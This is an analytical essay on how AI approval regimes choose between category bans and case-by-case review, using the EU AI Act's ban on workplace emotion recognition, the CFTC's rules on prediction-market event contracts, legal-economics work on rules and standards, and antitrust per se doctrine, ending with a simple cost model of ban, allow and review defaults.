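# Presumptive category bans versus case-by-case review in approving AI deployments

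## Approval by category and approval by case

An approval regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules by which a legislature, regulator, public agency or developer decides which AI systems people may use, and for what. These decision-makers can review each deployment (a particular use of an AI system, or the release of a model to users) separately, or decide in advance for a whole listed category. Case-by-case review fits the facts better but takes up reviewers' time. A list is quick to apply but imprecise, so it stops some harmless deployments (false refusals) and lets some harmful ones through (false approvals). Most working regimes combine the two methods.

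The European Union (EU) AI Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in places of education, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and software to infer from its staff's faces and voices whether they are getting angry.

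### From ban to free entry

The lawmakers had other options besides a ban. Under a category ban, the employer can't get approval even with a careful study showing that the software is accurate and that the staff don't mind it, because the lawmakers have already decided about all such software. Under a presumption of denial, the default is still no, but the study counts, and the employer gets approval if it can show that this call centre differs from the ones the lawmakers had in mind. Case-by-case review has no default for the category, and an official decides after looking at the software, the workplace and the safeguards. Under self-certification, the employer or the vendor declares that the software complies with the law and switches it on, and the regulator steps in only if it sees a reason to. With free entry, nobody files anything, and the law matters only once somebody complains of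 harm.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Evidence on emotion software is likely to be inconclusive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* recounts that the Act's drafters doubted both the software's scientific basis and its reliability. An employer with one small, ambiguous trial would fail to win approval under a presumption of denial, but could keep running the software under self-certification because the regulator would lack firm evidence for stopping it.

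| Rule | Who carries the burden of proof | Who pays for the inquiry | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category ban | The authority, but only on whether the system is in the category | Lawmakers, once, when they write the list; the authority, when someone disputes its scope | The system stays illegal |
| Presumption of denial | The applicant | The applicant gathers evidence and the reviewer checks it | The system stays out |
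| Case-by-case review | Whichever side the statute names, often the applicant | Applicant and reviewer, for every unit | The system waits, unless silence counts as consent after a deadline |
| Self-certification | The applicant vouches for compliance; the regulator must make the case for stopping it | The applicant, for every filing; the regulator, only for those it picks | The system goes ahead |
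| Free entry | Whoever claims harm | Injured people, courts and regulators, afterwards | The system goes ahead |

A banned AI system can still run until someone notices it. No official inspects emotion software before an employer in the EU installs it. National authorities act on their own initiative or after a complaint, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

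The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives exchanges, has moved along this scale. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) defines a derivative as a financial contract whose value derives from underlying assets or variables. An event contract is a derivative that pays out according to whether something happens. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed in June, recounts the history. From 1974 to 2000, an exchange had to show that a futures contract would not be contrary to the public interest before listing it. Since 2000, an exchange has been able to certify for itself that a contract complies with the law and open trading on the next business day. In 2010 Congress added a list of activities (unlawful acts, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming)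 and let the Commission prohibit an event contract involving any of them if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The burden of proof has therefore moved from the exchange to the Commission. If nobody can establish whether an event contract is contrary to the public interest, it can trade today, though it should have been rejected under the pre-2000 rule.

It is hard to tell how much the old burden mattered in practice. The CFTC reports that it never prohibited a futures contract for lacking an economic purpose, though this was a central part of the old test. But the agency makes this point while arguing against the test's return, and exchanges that expected to be refused may not have applied. In 1982, a witness from the Minneapolis Grain Exchange did tell Congress that approval was "very costly and time consuming".

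The exchange now also benefits if the Commission does nothing. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a review under the June proposal would count as concluded if the Commission issued no adverse order. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* notes that a contract could also trade for a while before the Commission found against it. The CFTC approved its final rule on December 4, 2026. A review may last up to 90 days and must begin within 10 days of listing, according to *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) by the crypto news site CoinLab.

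### Model, product or use

Every regime also has to choose its unit of review, the thing it approves or refuses. This can be a model, a product that a company builds on the model, or one use of that product. For the call centre, the outcome depends on that choice. *EU AI Act Shock*, an article in the trade publication UC Today, describes a typical installation in which a single voice engine analyses both ends of the call. Inferring the employee's emotions is illegal, while inferring the customer's is "high-risk", an EU category that brings duties but no ban, so no single decision on the whole product would be right. The European Commission advises companies in such cases to make sure they track no employees and have sufficient safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this advice a superficial treatment of the problem.

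The European Commission says the AI Act's duties for users do not apply to an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system privately at home, but the company that sells the system must still treat it as high-risk.

General-purpose systems make category bans harder to apply, because the provider of a model that can read emotions may not know whether a customer will use it on employees, shoppers or patients. The Commission acknowledges this, and expects the provider to prohibit banned uses in its terms, give proper instructions, and act if it learns that a customer is misusing the system. It also expects customers to obey the ban themselves.

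Reviewing the model instead would replace thousands of decisions with one. But a refusal would then rule out the therapist's use along with the call centre's, and an approval would rest on guesses about uses nobody has thought of yet. Governments do sometimes regulate whole models. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from two named models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws. Safety testing before release also applies to the model rather than to each use.

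### Membership, treatment and exceptions

Arguments about listed categories often fail to separate three questions: whether an item belongs to the category, whether lawmakers treat the category correctly, and whether this item deserves an exception.

Whether a ban covers a system depends on the facts of the case and the wording of the ban. The EU ban on inferring emotions applies to software that concludes a job candidate is happy, but not to software that only observes that the candidate is smiling, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The ban covers inferences from keystrokes and body posture but not from written text. Fatigue does not count as an emotion, so systems that watch for drowsy drivers are allowed under the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum cannot say whether the ban covers a meeting transcriber that incidentally infers emotions, or a system that detects moods.

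An EU ban applies only when all its conditions hold at once, and the European Commission writes that applying the list "will require a case-by-case assessment". A category ban removes the hearing on the merits, but somebody still has to determine whether a system belongs to the category, which can take real work for emotion software.

EU lawmakers are responsible for deciding whether to ban emotion software at work. Their reasons for the ban included the weak science and the power that employers and schools hold over people. The EU's two data protection bodies wanted to prohibit emotion inference generally, with exceptions for purposes such as health or research. An employer might argue that the ban already goes too far. Neither argument helps an official decide whether the existing ban covers the call centre's webcams, and if officials reconsidered the ban itself for every employer, they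 would turn it back into case-by-case review.

Exceptions apply to systems that plainly fall within the banned category. The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. A therapeutic device can qualify as medical, but a system that monitors staff for stress or burnout cannot, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, not protecting property or preventing fraud. The Commission also seems to allow emotion recognition for training staff, as long as the results are not shared with the human resources department and do not affect anyone's promotion. Technology's Legal Edge points out that this exemption does not appear in the Act. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so an employer who relied on it would be taking a risk.

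The record of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) shows the trouble with merging two questions, whether a contract falls in a listed category and whether it is contrary to the public interest. Congress wrote that the Commission "may" find a contract on a listed activity contrary to the public interest, so it may also find that the contract is not. In 2011 the agency nonetheless adopted a rule that banned contracts in all five categories. The rule neither defined the categories nor specifically required the public-interest analysis, and the law firm Cahill reports that nearly every effort to apply it has led to a dispute. When the prediction market Kalshi challenged a 2023 refusal, the court did not reach the public-interest question, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes, and the agency dropped its appeal in May 2025.

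In June 2026, the CFTC proposed asking first whether an item is an event contract, then whether it involves a listed activity, and only then whether that particular contract is contrary to the public interest. Involving a listed activity would trigger the public-interest review but no longer decide its outcome. According to CoinLab, the final rule keeps this order.

### Where the main AI regimes stand

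Most AI rules sit near one end of the scale or the other.

- **EU prohibited practices:** category bans, some with exceptions. Police who want to use live facial recognition in public under an exception need prior authorisation.
- **EU high-risk systems:** entry on conditions, closest to self-certification. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.
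- **EU minimal-risk systems:** free entry.
- **California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act:** free entry for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), with a duty to publish a safety framework.
- **Illinois's S.B. 315:** much the same, plus compulsory evaluation by a third party.
- **US federal policy on frontier models:** free entry, with a voluntary scheme that gives the government access before release.
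- **US agencies' own use of AI:** a rebuttable presumption that listed uses are high-impact, which brings extra safeguards rather than refusal.
- **Licensing proposals such as *Certified Safe* (2024):** case-by-case approval of frontier models by a regulator.

Few rules fall in the middle of the scale, partly for political reasons. CSIS finds that the most demanding US state bills failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law.

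### Why the CFTC and the FDA, and how far they help

Few AI regimes review individual deployments in advance, so most of the evidence on how such review works has to come from other fields. The CFTC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are useful examples because each combines listed categories with individual review and has done so for long enough to leave a record. The FDA sorts medical devices into classes by risk and examines many of them one at a time before sale. It had approved more than 800 devices containing AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. The CFTC dates from 1974, and the prediction markets it oversees traded more than $25 billion in 2025, but by June 2026 it had used its power to refuse contracts under the 2010 list only twice.

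Both agencies review narrower things than AI models. An event contract has fixed terms, and often pays either a set amount or nothing, so a reviewer can read all of it. A medical device has an intended use, and the reviewer can ask whether it is safe for that use. A general-purpose model has no such limits. Lessons from the two agencies should therefore apply fairly well to a single-purpose product, like the call centre's software, but much less well to the model underneath it.

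CFTC self-certification also depends on supervision that has no close equivalent in most AI law. An exchange must register with the agency before certifying any contract, list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and monitor trading afterwards. A legislature that copied the filing rule for AI developers without those duties would allow something close to free entry.

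## Estimating the number and cost of reviews: the CFTC's experience

A regulator that reviews cases individually needs to know roughly how many will arrive and how many hours each will take. AI regulators have little experience with either, but the CFTC has published figures on both for event contracts. Since 2011, it has also tried most of the available methods: a nominal ban, a few individual reviews, an attempt at a much wider ban, and now published expectations for how reviews will turn out.

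### What the Commission reviews

The price of an event contract works as a forecast. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 40 cents, the price implies a chance of about 40%. The CFTC counts these forecasts among the main benefits of prediction markets. Another benefit is hedging. For example, a hotel owner who loses money in wet summers could buy a contract that pays out when it rains.

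Exchanges can certify their own contracts, so the Commission never judges most of them individually. Its power under the 2010 statute covers only the five "enumerated activities" listed by Congress and, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule*, any similar activity the Commission adds by rule. The Commission can't use this power against a contract that involves none of these activities, even if it thinks the contract is pointless.

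Congress can also bar a subject from the exchanges. US commodities law covers practically all goods, services and interests except onions and film box-office receipts. The Commission approved event contracts on box-office receipts in 2010, and Congress excluded the receipts from the law the same year.

### Three reviews under the 2011 rule

The 2011 rule is only six paragraphs long, according to WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). It reads as a ban, but the Commission's explanation was more ambiguous. A legal document reprinted in the *2026 Membership Book* quotes the Commission as deciding to prohibit contracts on the listed activities and, in the same sentence, to consider individual submissions "on a case-by-case basis". That could mean a ban with individual checks on whether a contract falls under it, or a judgment of every contract on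 its merits.

By its own count, the agency has carried out three 90-day reviews since then. In 2012 the Commission prohibited contracts on US elections proposed by the exchange Nadex. ErisX withdrew its proposed contracts on American football games in 2021, before the Commission decided. In 2023 the Commission prohibited Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. Both prohibitions rested partly on the view that betting on an election is gaming.

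Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal district court in Washington ruled that elections are neither gaming nor unlawful activity. The contracts were therefore outside the list, and the Commission had no power to ask whether they served the public interest, so any time its staff had spent on that question was wasted. A reviewer can't always avoid this, but it is a good reason to decide whether an application falls in the category before starting on the merits, especially when the applicant can afford to sue.

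### The attempt to ban whole categories

By 2024 the Commission was worried about the number of new event contracts. According to *Event Contracts* (2024), the rule it proposed that year, exchanges listed about five a year from 2006 to 2020, then 131 in 2021 and a similar number each year afterwards. The subjects had also expanded from traditional ones like economic indicators to Oscar winners, Supreme Court cases and the discovery of planets outside the solar system. Several companies interested in offering more such contracts had applied to become exchanges.

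The Commission proposed to treat every contract involving an enumerated activity as contrary to the public interest, without reviewing contracts individually. It also proposed a broad definition of gaming that included elections, awards, and anything that happened or failed to happen "in connection with" a game.

Staff time was a large part of the justification. The Commission wrote that a single review "consumes hundreds of hours of staff time", and it expected clearer categories to reduce the number of doubtful filings. Exchanges would also benefit, because they could learn that a product was forbidden before spending money on its design.

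Supporters could also cite Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the Senate committee that oversees the CFTC in 2010. She told the Senate that year that contracts on events like the Super Bowl would serve no real commercial purpose and that people would use them only for gambling. If that is true of nearly every contract in a category, spending hundreds of hours reviewing each one will mostly produce the same answer. Eight senators and the consumer group Public Citizen have also supported category bans.

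CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger voted against the proposal. Mersinger (2024) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Proposed Rulemaking* that the word "may" in the statute leaves the finding to the Commission's discretion, so the Commission had to look at each contract first. The Commission replied that the statute did not require it to decide contract by contract.

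Mersinger answered by pointing to another provision of the same 2010 law, which requires the Commission to decide which swaps (a broad class of derivatives) must go through a clearing house. Congress expressly let the Commission make that decision for "any group, category, type, or class", but the provision on event contracts has no such words. The argument is respectable, though courts don't always read so much into a difference in drafting. The Commission withdrew the proposal before any court could rule on it.

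The dissent also noted that under the ban, a contract on whether Taylor Swift would attend a Kansas City Chiefs game would count as gaming, while one on whether she would attend a Beyoncé concert would not. The Commission justified the ban largely by the economic-purpose test from before 2000, which asks whether traders can use a contract to hedge or set prices. Mersinger pointed out that weather contracts would often fail part of that test too, yet they would stay legal because weather isn't on the list. The Commission had also applied the test to the terms of individual futures contracts, never to all wheat futures at once.

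The objection that applies to any category ban is that the Commission would prohibit contracts "sight unseen", including useful ones that nobody had designed yet. The other objections count less against category bans in general. A narrower definition of gaming would fix the Taylor Swift problem, and Mersinger accepted that the category could include the outcome of a game or an injury that affects it. The odd treatment of weather comes from the list that Congress wrote.

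The 2024 ban would have removed contracts on elections and sports, but the best evidence that event contracts are useful concerns forecasts of the economy. In 2026 the CFTC cited work by the economists Diercks, Katz and Wright, who found that Kalshi's macroeconomic markets had advantages over forecasts from surveys and traditional derivatives. The ban would have left those markets alone because economic indicators are not an enumerated activity. Sports events affect local businesses, which could in principle use the contracts to hedge, but that is weaker evidence than a record of good forecasts.

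The Commission withdrew the proposal on February 4, 2026, under a new chairman, Michael Selig. PolicyRisk's *Event Contracts; Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Action* (2026) attributes the decision to state laws and court cases that had left it unclear who was in charge of these markets.

### How many contracts, and how many hours

By then, the number of event contracts had grown well beyond the levels that worried the Commission in 2024. Exchanges listed roughly 1,600 new event contracts in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. More than 8,000 were trading in May 2026, and one large market had 162,000 listed daily in April.

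"Hundreds of hours" is vague, but if a review takes 300 hours and an employee works 1,800 hours a year, one employee can complete six reviews a year. The table uses that rate to estimate the staff needed to review everything in each published count.

| Series | Number | Staff-years to review all | Staff-years to review 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contracts per year, 2006–2020 | 5 | 0.8 | under 0.01 |
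| New contracts in 2021, by the 2024 count | 131 | 22 | 0.2 |
| New contracts in 2025 | 1,600 | 267 | 2.7 |
| Contracts trading in May 2026 | 8,000 | 1,333 | 13 |
| Contracts listed daily on one large market, April 2026 | 162,000 | 27,000 | 270 |

One person could have reviewed every new contract with time to spare when there were five a year. Reviewing all 8,000 would take about 1,333 staff-years, more than the agency's entire staff could work in a year. Reviewing 1% of them would take about 13 staff-years.

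The rows measure different things and don't form a single trend. A regulator that reviews each contract once, on arrival, should plan its permanent staff around the number of new contracts per year. The 8,000 contracts trading in May are closer to the backlog the agency would face if it decided to go back over everything already on the market. The 162,000 figure is larger than the count for all exchanges a month later, so it must be based on a different definition of a contract. An exchange can file a single set of terms, such as "this team will win this game", and then offer it for many teams and dates. The Commission's 2024 and 2026 proposals also give different counts for the same year, 2021.

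The choice of unit can therefore matter more than the hours per review. Suppose a vendor sells the call-centre software from the previous section to 500 employers. At the CFTC's rate, reviewing the product once takes a sixth of a staff-year, while reviewing all 500 installations takes 83 staff-years. A regulator would have to decide whether the workplaces differ enough to justify separate reviews.

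The 1% figure also leaves out the cost of finding the 1%. Someone has to look at all 8,000 contracts, at least briefly. If that takes an hour each, it adds about 4 staff-years to the 13. If it takes five hours, it adds 22, and the sorting costs more than the reviews. In general, with N cases, s hours to screen each one, a share f that goes on to full review, h hours per review and H working hours in a year, the load in staff-years is:

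N × (s + f × h) / H

A category list is one way to make s small, since checking whether a contract concerns a war is usually quicker than judging whether it is harmful. That advantage is lost when people dispute what a category covers, as they did over whether election contracts count as gaming.

Deadlines also increase the number of staff an agency needs. Thirteen people can do 80 reviews a year if the cases arrive evenly. If all 80 arrive together and the law allows 90 days, each person has about 444 working hours before the deadline, so the agency needs about 54 people. Event contracts tend to arrive in bunches because exchanges list them around elections and sports seasons.

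There is reason to doubt the 300-hour estimate. The Commission gave it while arguing for a rule that would have made reviews unnecessary, and had done only three reviews. All three concerned new kinds of contract, so later reviews of similar contracts might go faster. On the other hand, the estimate may not include time spent on lawsuits, and Kalshi's lasted well over a year. Even at 100 hours per review, the 8,000 contracts would need 444 staff-years, so the agency still couldn't review them all. The estimate for a small sample is much less certain, since 80 reviews could take anywhere from 4 staff-years at 100 hours each to 40 staff-years at 900 hours each.

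Three reviews at 300 hours each come to 900 hours, or half a staff-year spread over fifteen years. The CFTC has therefore never had a workload close to those in the table. It kept its workload low by letting nearly everything through, which the law allowed because exchanges could self-certify. Another regulator therefore can't learn from the CFTC's record how a large programme of individual review would perform.

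### Expectations in place of bans

The rule that the Commission proposed in June 2026 and approved on December 4 deals with the load differently. With membership in a listed category no longer decisive, the Commission has published how it expects reviews of various kinds of contract to end:

- **Terrorism, assassination and war:** it expects to find contracts that settle directly on these contrary to the public interest in the "overwhelming majority" of cases, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).
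- **Player injuries, refereeing decisions, fights, single actions by particular players, and sport below college level:** contrary to the public interest. This list comes from a letter by Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann, which is quoted by Sieroty (2026), in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*.
- **Slot machines and casino table games:** barred, by Sieroty's account. The June proposal had called games of random chance "likely" contrary to the public interest.
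- **Overall results of professional or college sports:** "unlikely" to be contrary to the public interest, especially if the outcome is easy to verify and the exchange monitors trading and works with the sport's governing body.

Not everything fits into one of these groups. The Commission's proposal would treat tournament poker differently from games of pure chance because skill matters over many rounds, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming, Draws Line on Micro-Bets*.

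Even when the Commission expects to refuse a contract, it still has to open a review, make a finding and issue an order, so the expectation falls short of a presumption of denial. If it does none of this, even a contract on a war can keep trading. Accounts of the rule differ on how firm the expectations are. Havemann writes that contracts on injuries "will be" contrary to the public interest, while EconoTimes stresses that the rule does not automatically prohibit contracts on the enumerated activities.

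The expectations save work mainly when they favor approval. The Congressional Research Service reports that sports made up more than 85% of trading volume on Kalshi. The share had fallen to 58% by November 2026, but gaming is still a huge category. Suppose that half of the 8,000 contracts concern sports. Fully reviewing all 4,000 would take 667 staff-years. If staff can quickly set aside 95% of them as ordinary bets on who wins, reviewing the remaining 200 would take about 33 staff-years. That is still far more reviewing than the CFTC has ever done, but an agency could conceivably hire enough staff to do it.

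Narrower definitions also reduce the review workload. Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that a contract now "involves" an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout. Gaming now means recreation or entertainment under set rules, with measurable results that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. Elections don't fit that description, so the Commission has in effect accepted the court's view of them.

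The final rule appears to keep the main terms of the June proposal on all these points. Under the 90-day review timetable reported by EconoTimes, the exchange must receive the Commission's written concerns by day 15 and can answer by day 30 with changes or safeguards. Staff may recommend a decision by day 60, the exchange can respond again by day 70, and the Commission has until day 90 to issue an order. The exchange can agree to an extension or ask for one.

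Under the June proposal, trading could continue during a review, whereas the 2011 rule required the Commission to ask the exchange to suspend the contract. Three months of trading may not matter much for a contract on an election two years away. But if an exchange lists a contract on Wednesday about Sunday's football game, the contract will have paid out before the written concerns are due. Reviewing it can only affect later contracts like it, so the Commission will in effect be judging the type of contract.

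Critics think the agency has made it too hard to stop a contract. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, argues that industry-friendly regulators are misapplying the statute and burdening themselves with unnecessary procedure. The timetable gives this some support, because the Commission has to meet a series of deadlines before it can refuse a contract, while an exchange can let the 90 days run out. When reviewers are overloaded under this system, contracts go through by default, whereas if exchanges needed approval first, contracts would wait in a queue.

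The Commission's defence is that exchanges now know the factors, process and timing in advance. They can also still fix a contract by changing its terms, which they could not do under a category ban. Neither side has much evidence yet, because the rule does not take effect until 60 days after publication in the *Federal Register*.

### What the old ban did anyway

The 2011 rule also influenced a 2026 court decision, long after the agency had stopped treating it as a ban. Nevada's gambling regulators wanted to apply state law to Kalshi's sports contracts, and Kalshi argued that only the CFTC could regulate them. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada, holding that the contracts were sports wagers and not swaps. According to Havemann, the judges relied heavily on the 2011 rule, which they read as a categorical prohibition on gaming contracts. In September of that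 year, the same court held that two Native American tribes were likely to win their claim that Kalshi's sports contracts broke federal law governing gambling on tribal lands.

The regulator hardly used its category ban, but the ban helped a state act against a market that the regulator was content to allow. Havemann now argues that the final rule makes the court's reading "moot", and the judges had said that their reading would hold only until the Commission changed the rule. Kalshi could still lose, because the court also held that the contracts are not swaps, and the tribes rely on a different statute. Kalshi plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

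A ban on sports contracts would have disrupted almost nobody in 2011, when exchanges were listing about five event contracts a year. The market has since grown so large that a ban would disrupt far more people. Gayed reports that about 1.55 million customer accounts traded some $6 billion of sports contracts in December 2025. According to an analyst's note quoted by Sieroty, the monthly figure was $18.8 billion by November 2026, slightly more than Americans bet through online sportsbooks that month.

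## Choosing a default: ban, allow or review

Lawmakers designing an AI regime can choose a different default from the CFTC's, which lets contracts through. To compare the alternatives, they can draw on legal economists' research into how precise a law should be, and on antitrust lawyers' decades of debate about when a court may condemn a business practice without studying it.

### Rules and standards

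A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while judges or officials decide what a standard requires afterwards. A category ban is a rule. Case-by-case review usually applies a standard, such as whether a deployment is in the public interest, but applicants get the answer before they deploy, though often after paying to develop the product.

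Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, argued that legislatures should choose between the two by total cost. Fon and Parisi (2004), in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, express the choice as a formula. In simplified form, lawmakers pick the level of detail, x, that maximizes:

N × V(x) − F(x) − N × C(x)

N is the number of times officials apply the law, V is the law's value each time, F is the one-off cost of writing it, and C is the cost of each application. A more detailed law costs more to write but is cheaper to apply and easier for people to follow. Detail is therefore worth the cost when many similar cases arise. If cases are rare and varied, lawmakers waste effort writing rules for situations that never occur.

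Detailed rules also go out of date faster, as Ehrlich and Posner pointed out, so a changing field favors standards. AI has many deployments and changes rapidly. In Fon and Parisi's model, these push in opposite directions, so the best level of detail could be higher or lower. Lawmakers may be able to make rules last longer by writing them about uses, since "inferring employees' emotions" can mean the same thing after the technology has changed completely.

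Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), uses the example of a US rule that commercial pilots must stop flying at 60. Regulators could instead have barred pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk of an accident", or published tables combining age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other factors. Anyone can apply the age limit, but it grounds safe pilots and may let some dangerous younger ones keep flying. The "unreasonable risk" standard is close to what regulators want, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables might be accurate, but they would be hard to use. Diver also doubts that the age limit saves as much work as it seems to, because pilots will ask for waivers, and processing those requests involves much of the same work as judging pilots individually.

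According to Diver, licensing officials tend to use less precise standards than officials who enforce prohibitions, because licensing requires them to predict how something complicated will turn out. Driving licences and others that officials issue in large numbers, with little at stake in each, are an exception. Approving an AI deployment also requires a prediction, so the same reasoning suggests clear rules for the many minor deployments and more individual judgment for the few important ones.

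### Rules that cover too much or too little

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes rules as "entrenched generalizations". Lawmakers who want responsible drivers set a minimum age of 16, knowing that some 15-year-olds would drive carefully and some adults don't. An official who ignored the age limit whenever it led to the wrong result would be treating it as a rule of thumb. The age limit, like a category ban on AI, only works as a rule if officials follow it even in cases it fits badly.

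Schauer also gives the example of a restaurant that bans dogs. The ban is too broad if it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and too narrow if it lets in a bear. Admitting the guide dog seems a smaller use of power than extending the rule to bears, which it doesn't cover. If the same is true of AI, officials can more easily exempt a harmless deployment from a list than add a harmful one later, which is a reason to draft lists slightly too broadly. But Schauer notes that this intuition depends on assuming that wrongly using official power is worse than wrongly failing to use it, and someone harmed by an unlisted AI system might disagree.

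Under an intermediate position, which Schauer calls "rule-sensitive particularism", the official decides each case on all the relevant facts but counts the value of having a rule as one of them. A reviewer would then approve a listed deployment only if its benefits were large enough to justify making the list less predictable.

### How antitrust law divides cases

US antitrust courts use both category bans and case-by-case review. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs the good and bad effects of a business practice. Under the "per se" rule, it condemns any practice in a listed category without considering the benefits. *Tracing the Evolving Scope of the Rule of Reason* (Rooney, Fleming and Polizzano, 2021) reports that the rule of reason is the normal method and that the per se rule now covers only certain agreements between competitors, such as price fixing.

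Courts have moved practices from one method to the other, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with minimum resale prices in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007). Leegin, which made belts and accessories, refused to supply shops that sold them below its suggested prices. When a Texas shop discounted them by 20%, Leegin stopped supplying it, and the shop sued. Leegin wanted an expert to testify that its policy helped competition, but the trial court excluded the testimony because a 1911 precedent made minimum resale prices illegal per se. The jury awarded the shop $1.2 million, which the court tripled.

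The U.S. Supreme Court overruled the 1911 precedent by five votes to four. It held that a per se rule is appropriate only if courts have considerable experience with a practice and can confidently predict that they would condemn it in all or almost all cases. Saving administrative effort, the Court said, isn't a sufficient reason. Few AI uses would meet this test today, because regulators have little experience with them. But judges use the test to apply a broad old statute, and a legislature is free to ban things on weaker evidence.

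The main theory behind this caution comes from Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, who wanted the legal system to minimize the sum of three costs:

- harmful practices that escape condemnation
- beneficial practices that courts condemn or deter
- the cost of running the system

Easterbrook thought that in antitrust, courts should prefer to err by letting practices through, because most cooperation between firms is beneficial and a monopolist's high prices eventually attract competitors, whereas nothing automatically corrects a mistaken ban. Firms accused of a banned practice usually deny doing it, so judges rarely hear why it might be useful. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the 1911 precedent, noting that the defendant hadn't asked the trial court to do so, and the precedent stood until 2007.

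Easterbrook also criticized the rule of reason, under which courts consider so many factors that "nothing is dispositive". He argued that twelve economists with all the data and unlimited computing power would still disagree about whether a practice was beneficial. He proposed that courts begin with a few easier questions, such as whether the firm has enough market power to harm anyone. A case involving the television maker Sylvania lasted more than a decade, although the firm sold only about 5% of America's sets and had over 100 rivals. An AI regulator could similarly begin by asking whether a deployment would do serious damage if it failed completely.

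Other scholars dispute the preference for allowing practices by default. *Taking the error out of 'error cost' analysis* argues that antitrust conservatives overstate how often courts condemn good practices and how much those mistakes matter, while understating the opposite error of allowing harmful ones. The disagreement has continued in the technology industry, and *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021) recounts proposals to shift the burden of proof onto large digital firms.

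For AI, the argument that markets correct themselves is strongest when the customer suffers the harm. A company will probably stop paying for a chatbot that gives it bad advice, but it has much less reason to stop paying for software that harms its employees.

### A model of the three defaults

A simple model can compare the defaults. Suppose that 100 employers want to deploy AI systems of the same general kind. A share p of the deployments is harmful, and each of those does harm H. Each of the others brings a benefit B. Reviewers stop a share s of the harmful deployments and clear a share r of the harmless ones, and each review costs c. The average value per deployment is then:

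- **Allow all:** (1 − p)B − pH
- **Ban all:** 0
- **Review all:** (1 − p)rB − p(1 − s)H − c

In this invented example, 30% of deployments are harmful, H = 10 and B = 2. Reviewers stop 80% of the harmful deployments and clear 90% of the harmless ones, and each review costs 0.5. The units could be thousands of dollars or any other common measure of costs and benefits.

If regulators allow everything, the 70 harmless deployments bring benefits of 140 and the 30 harmful ones cause harm of 300, for a total of −160. If they ban everything, the total is 0. If they review everything, they approve 63 harmless deployments worth 126, wrongly approve six harmful ones that cause harm of 60, and spend 50 on reviews. The total is +16, so review is narrowly the best option.

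Suppose the reviewers are rushed and stop only 60% of the harmful deployments. They miss 12 instead of six, the total falls to −44, and a ban is better. With the other numbers unchanged, review is better than a ban only if reviewers stop more than about 75% of the harmful deployments.

| Assumptions, for 100 deployments | Allow all | Ban all | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% harmful, reviewers stop 80% of them | −160 | 0 | +16 |
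| 30% harmful, reviewers stop 60% of them | −160 | 0 | −44 |
| 5% harmful, reviewers stop 80% of them | +140 | 0 | +111 |

In the last row, allowing everything is the best default. Reviewers prevent 40 of harm and block only 19 of benefits, but they cost 50. Reviews that take hundreds of hours each, like the CFTC's, make sense only when a lot depends on the answer.

With the careful reviewers, allowing everything is best if fewer than about 9% of deployments are harmful, and a ban is best if more than about 34% are. Review is best in between. With the rushed reviewers, review is best only between roughly 11% and 22%.

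The model also helps with Easterbrook's example of "tying", where a firm sells one product only to customers who buy another. If 5% of tying arrangements are harmful and courts err 10% of the time, they will condemn about twice as many good arrangements as bad ones (9.5 and 4.5 out of every 100). But counting the mistakes isn't enough without knowing how much harm each kind does. If each bad arrangement does 10 units of harm and each good one brings 2 units of benefit, the courts prevent 45 units of harm and lose 19 units of benefit. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of the court cases.

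### Who applies under a presumption of denial

In the model, regulators review every deployment. Under a presumption of denial, they would review only those whose owners apply, and the rest would stay banned. Suppose that 35 of the 70 harmless deployments and six of the 30 harmful ones apply. Reviewers with the original accuracy would approve harmless deployments worth 63, mistakenly approve harmful ones that do 12 of harm on average, and spend 20.5 on reviews. The net benefit would be 30.5, nearly twice that of reviewing everything.

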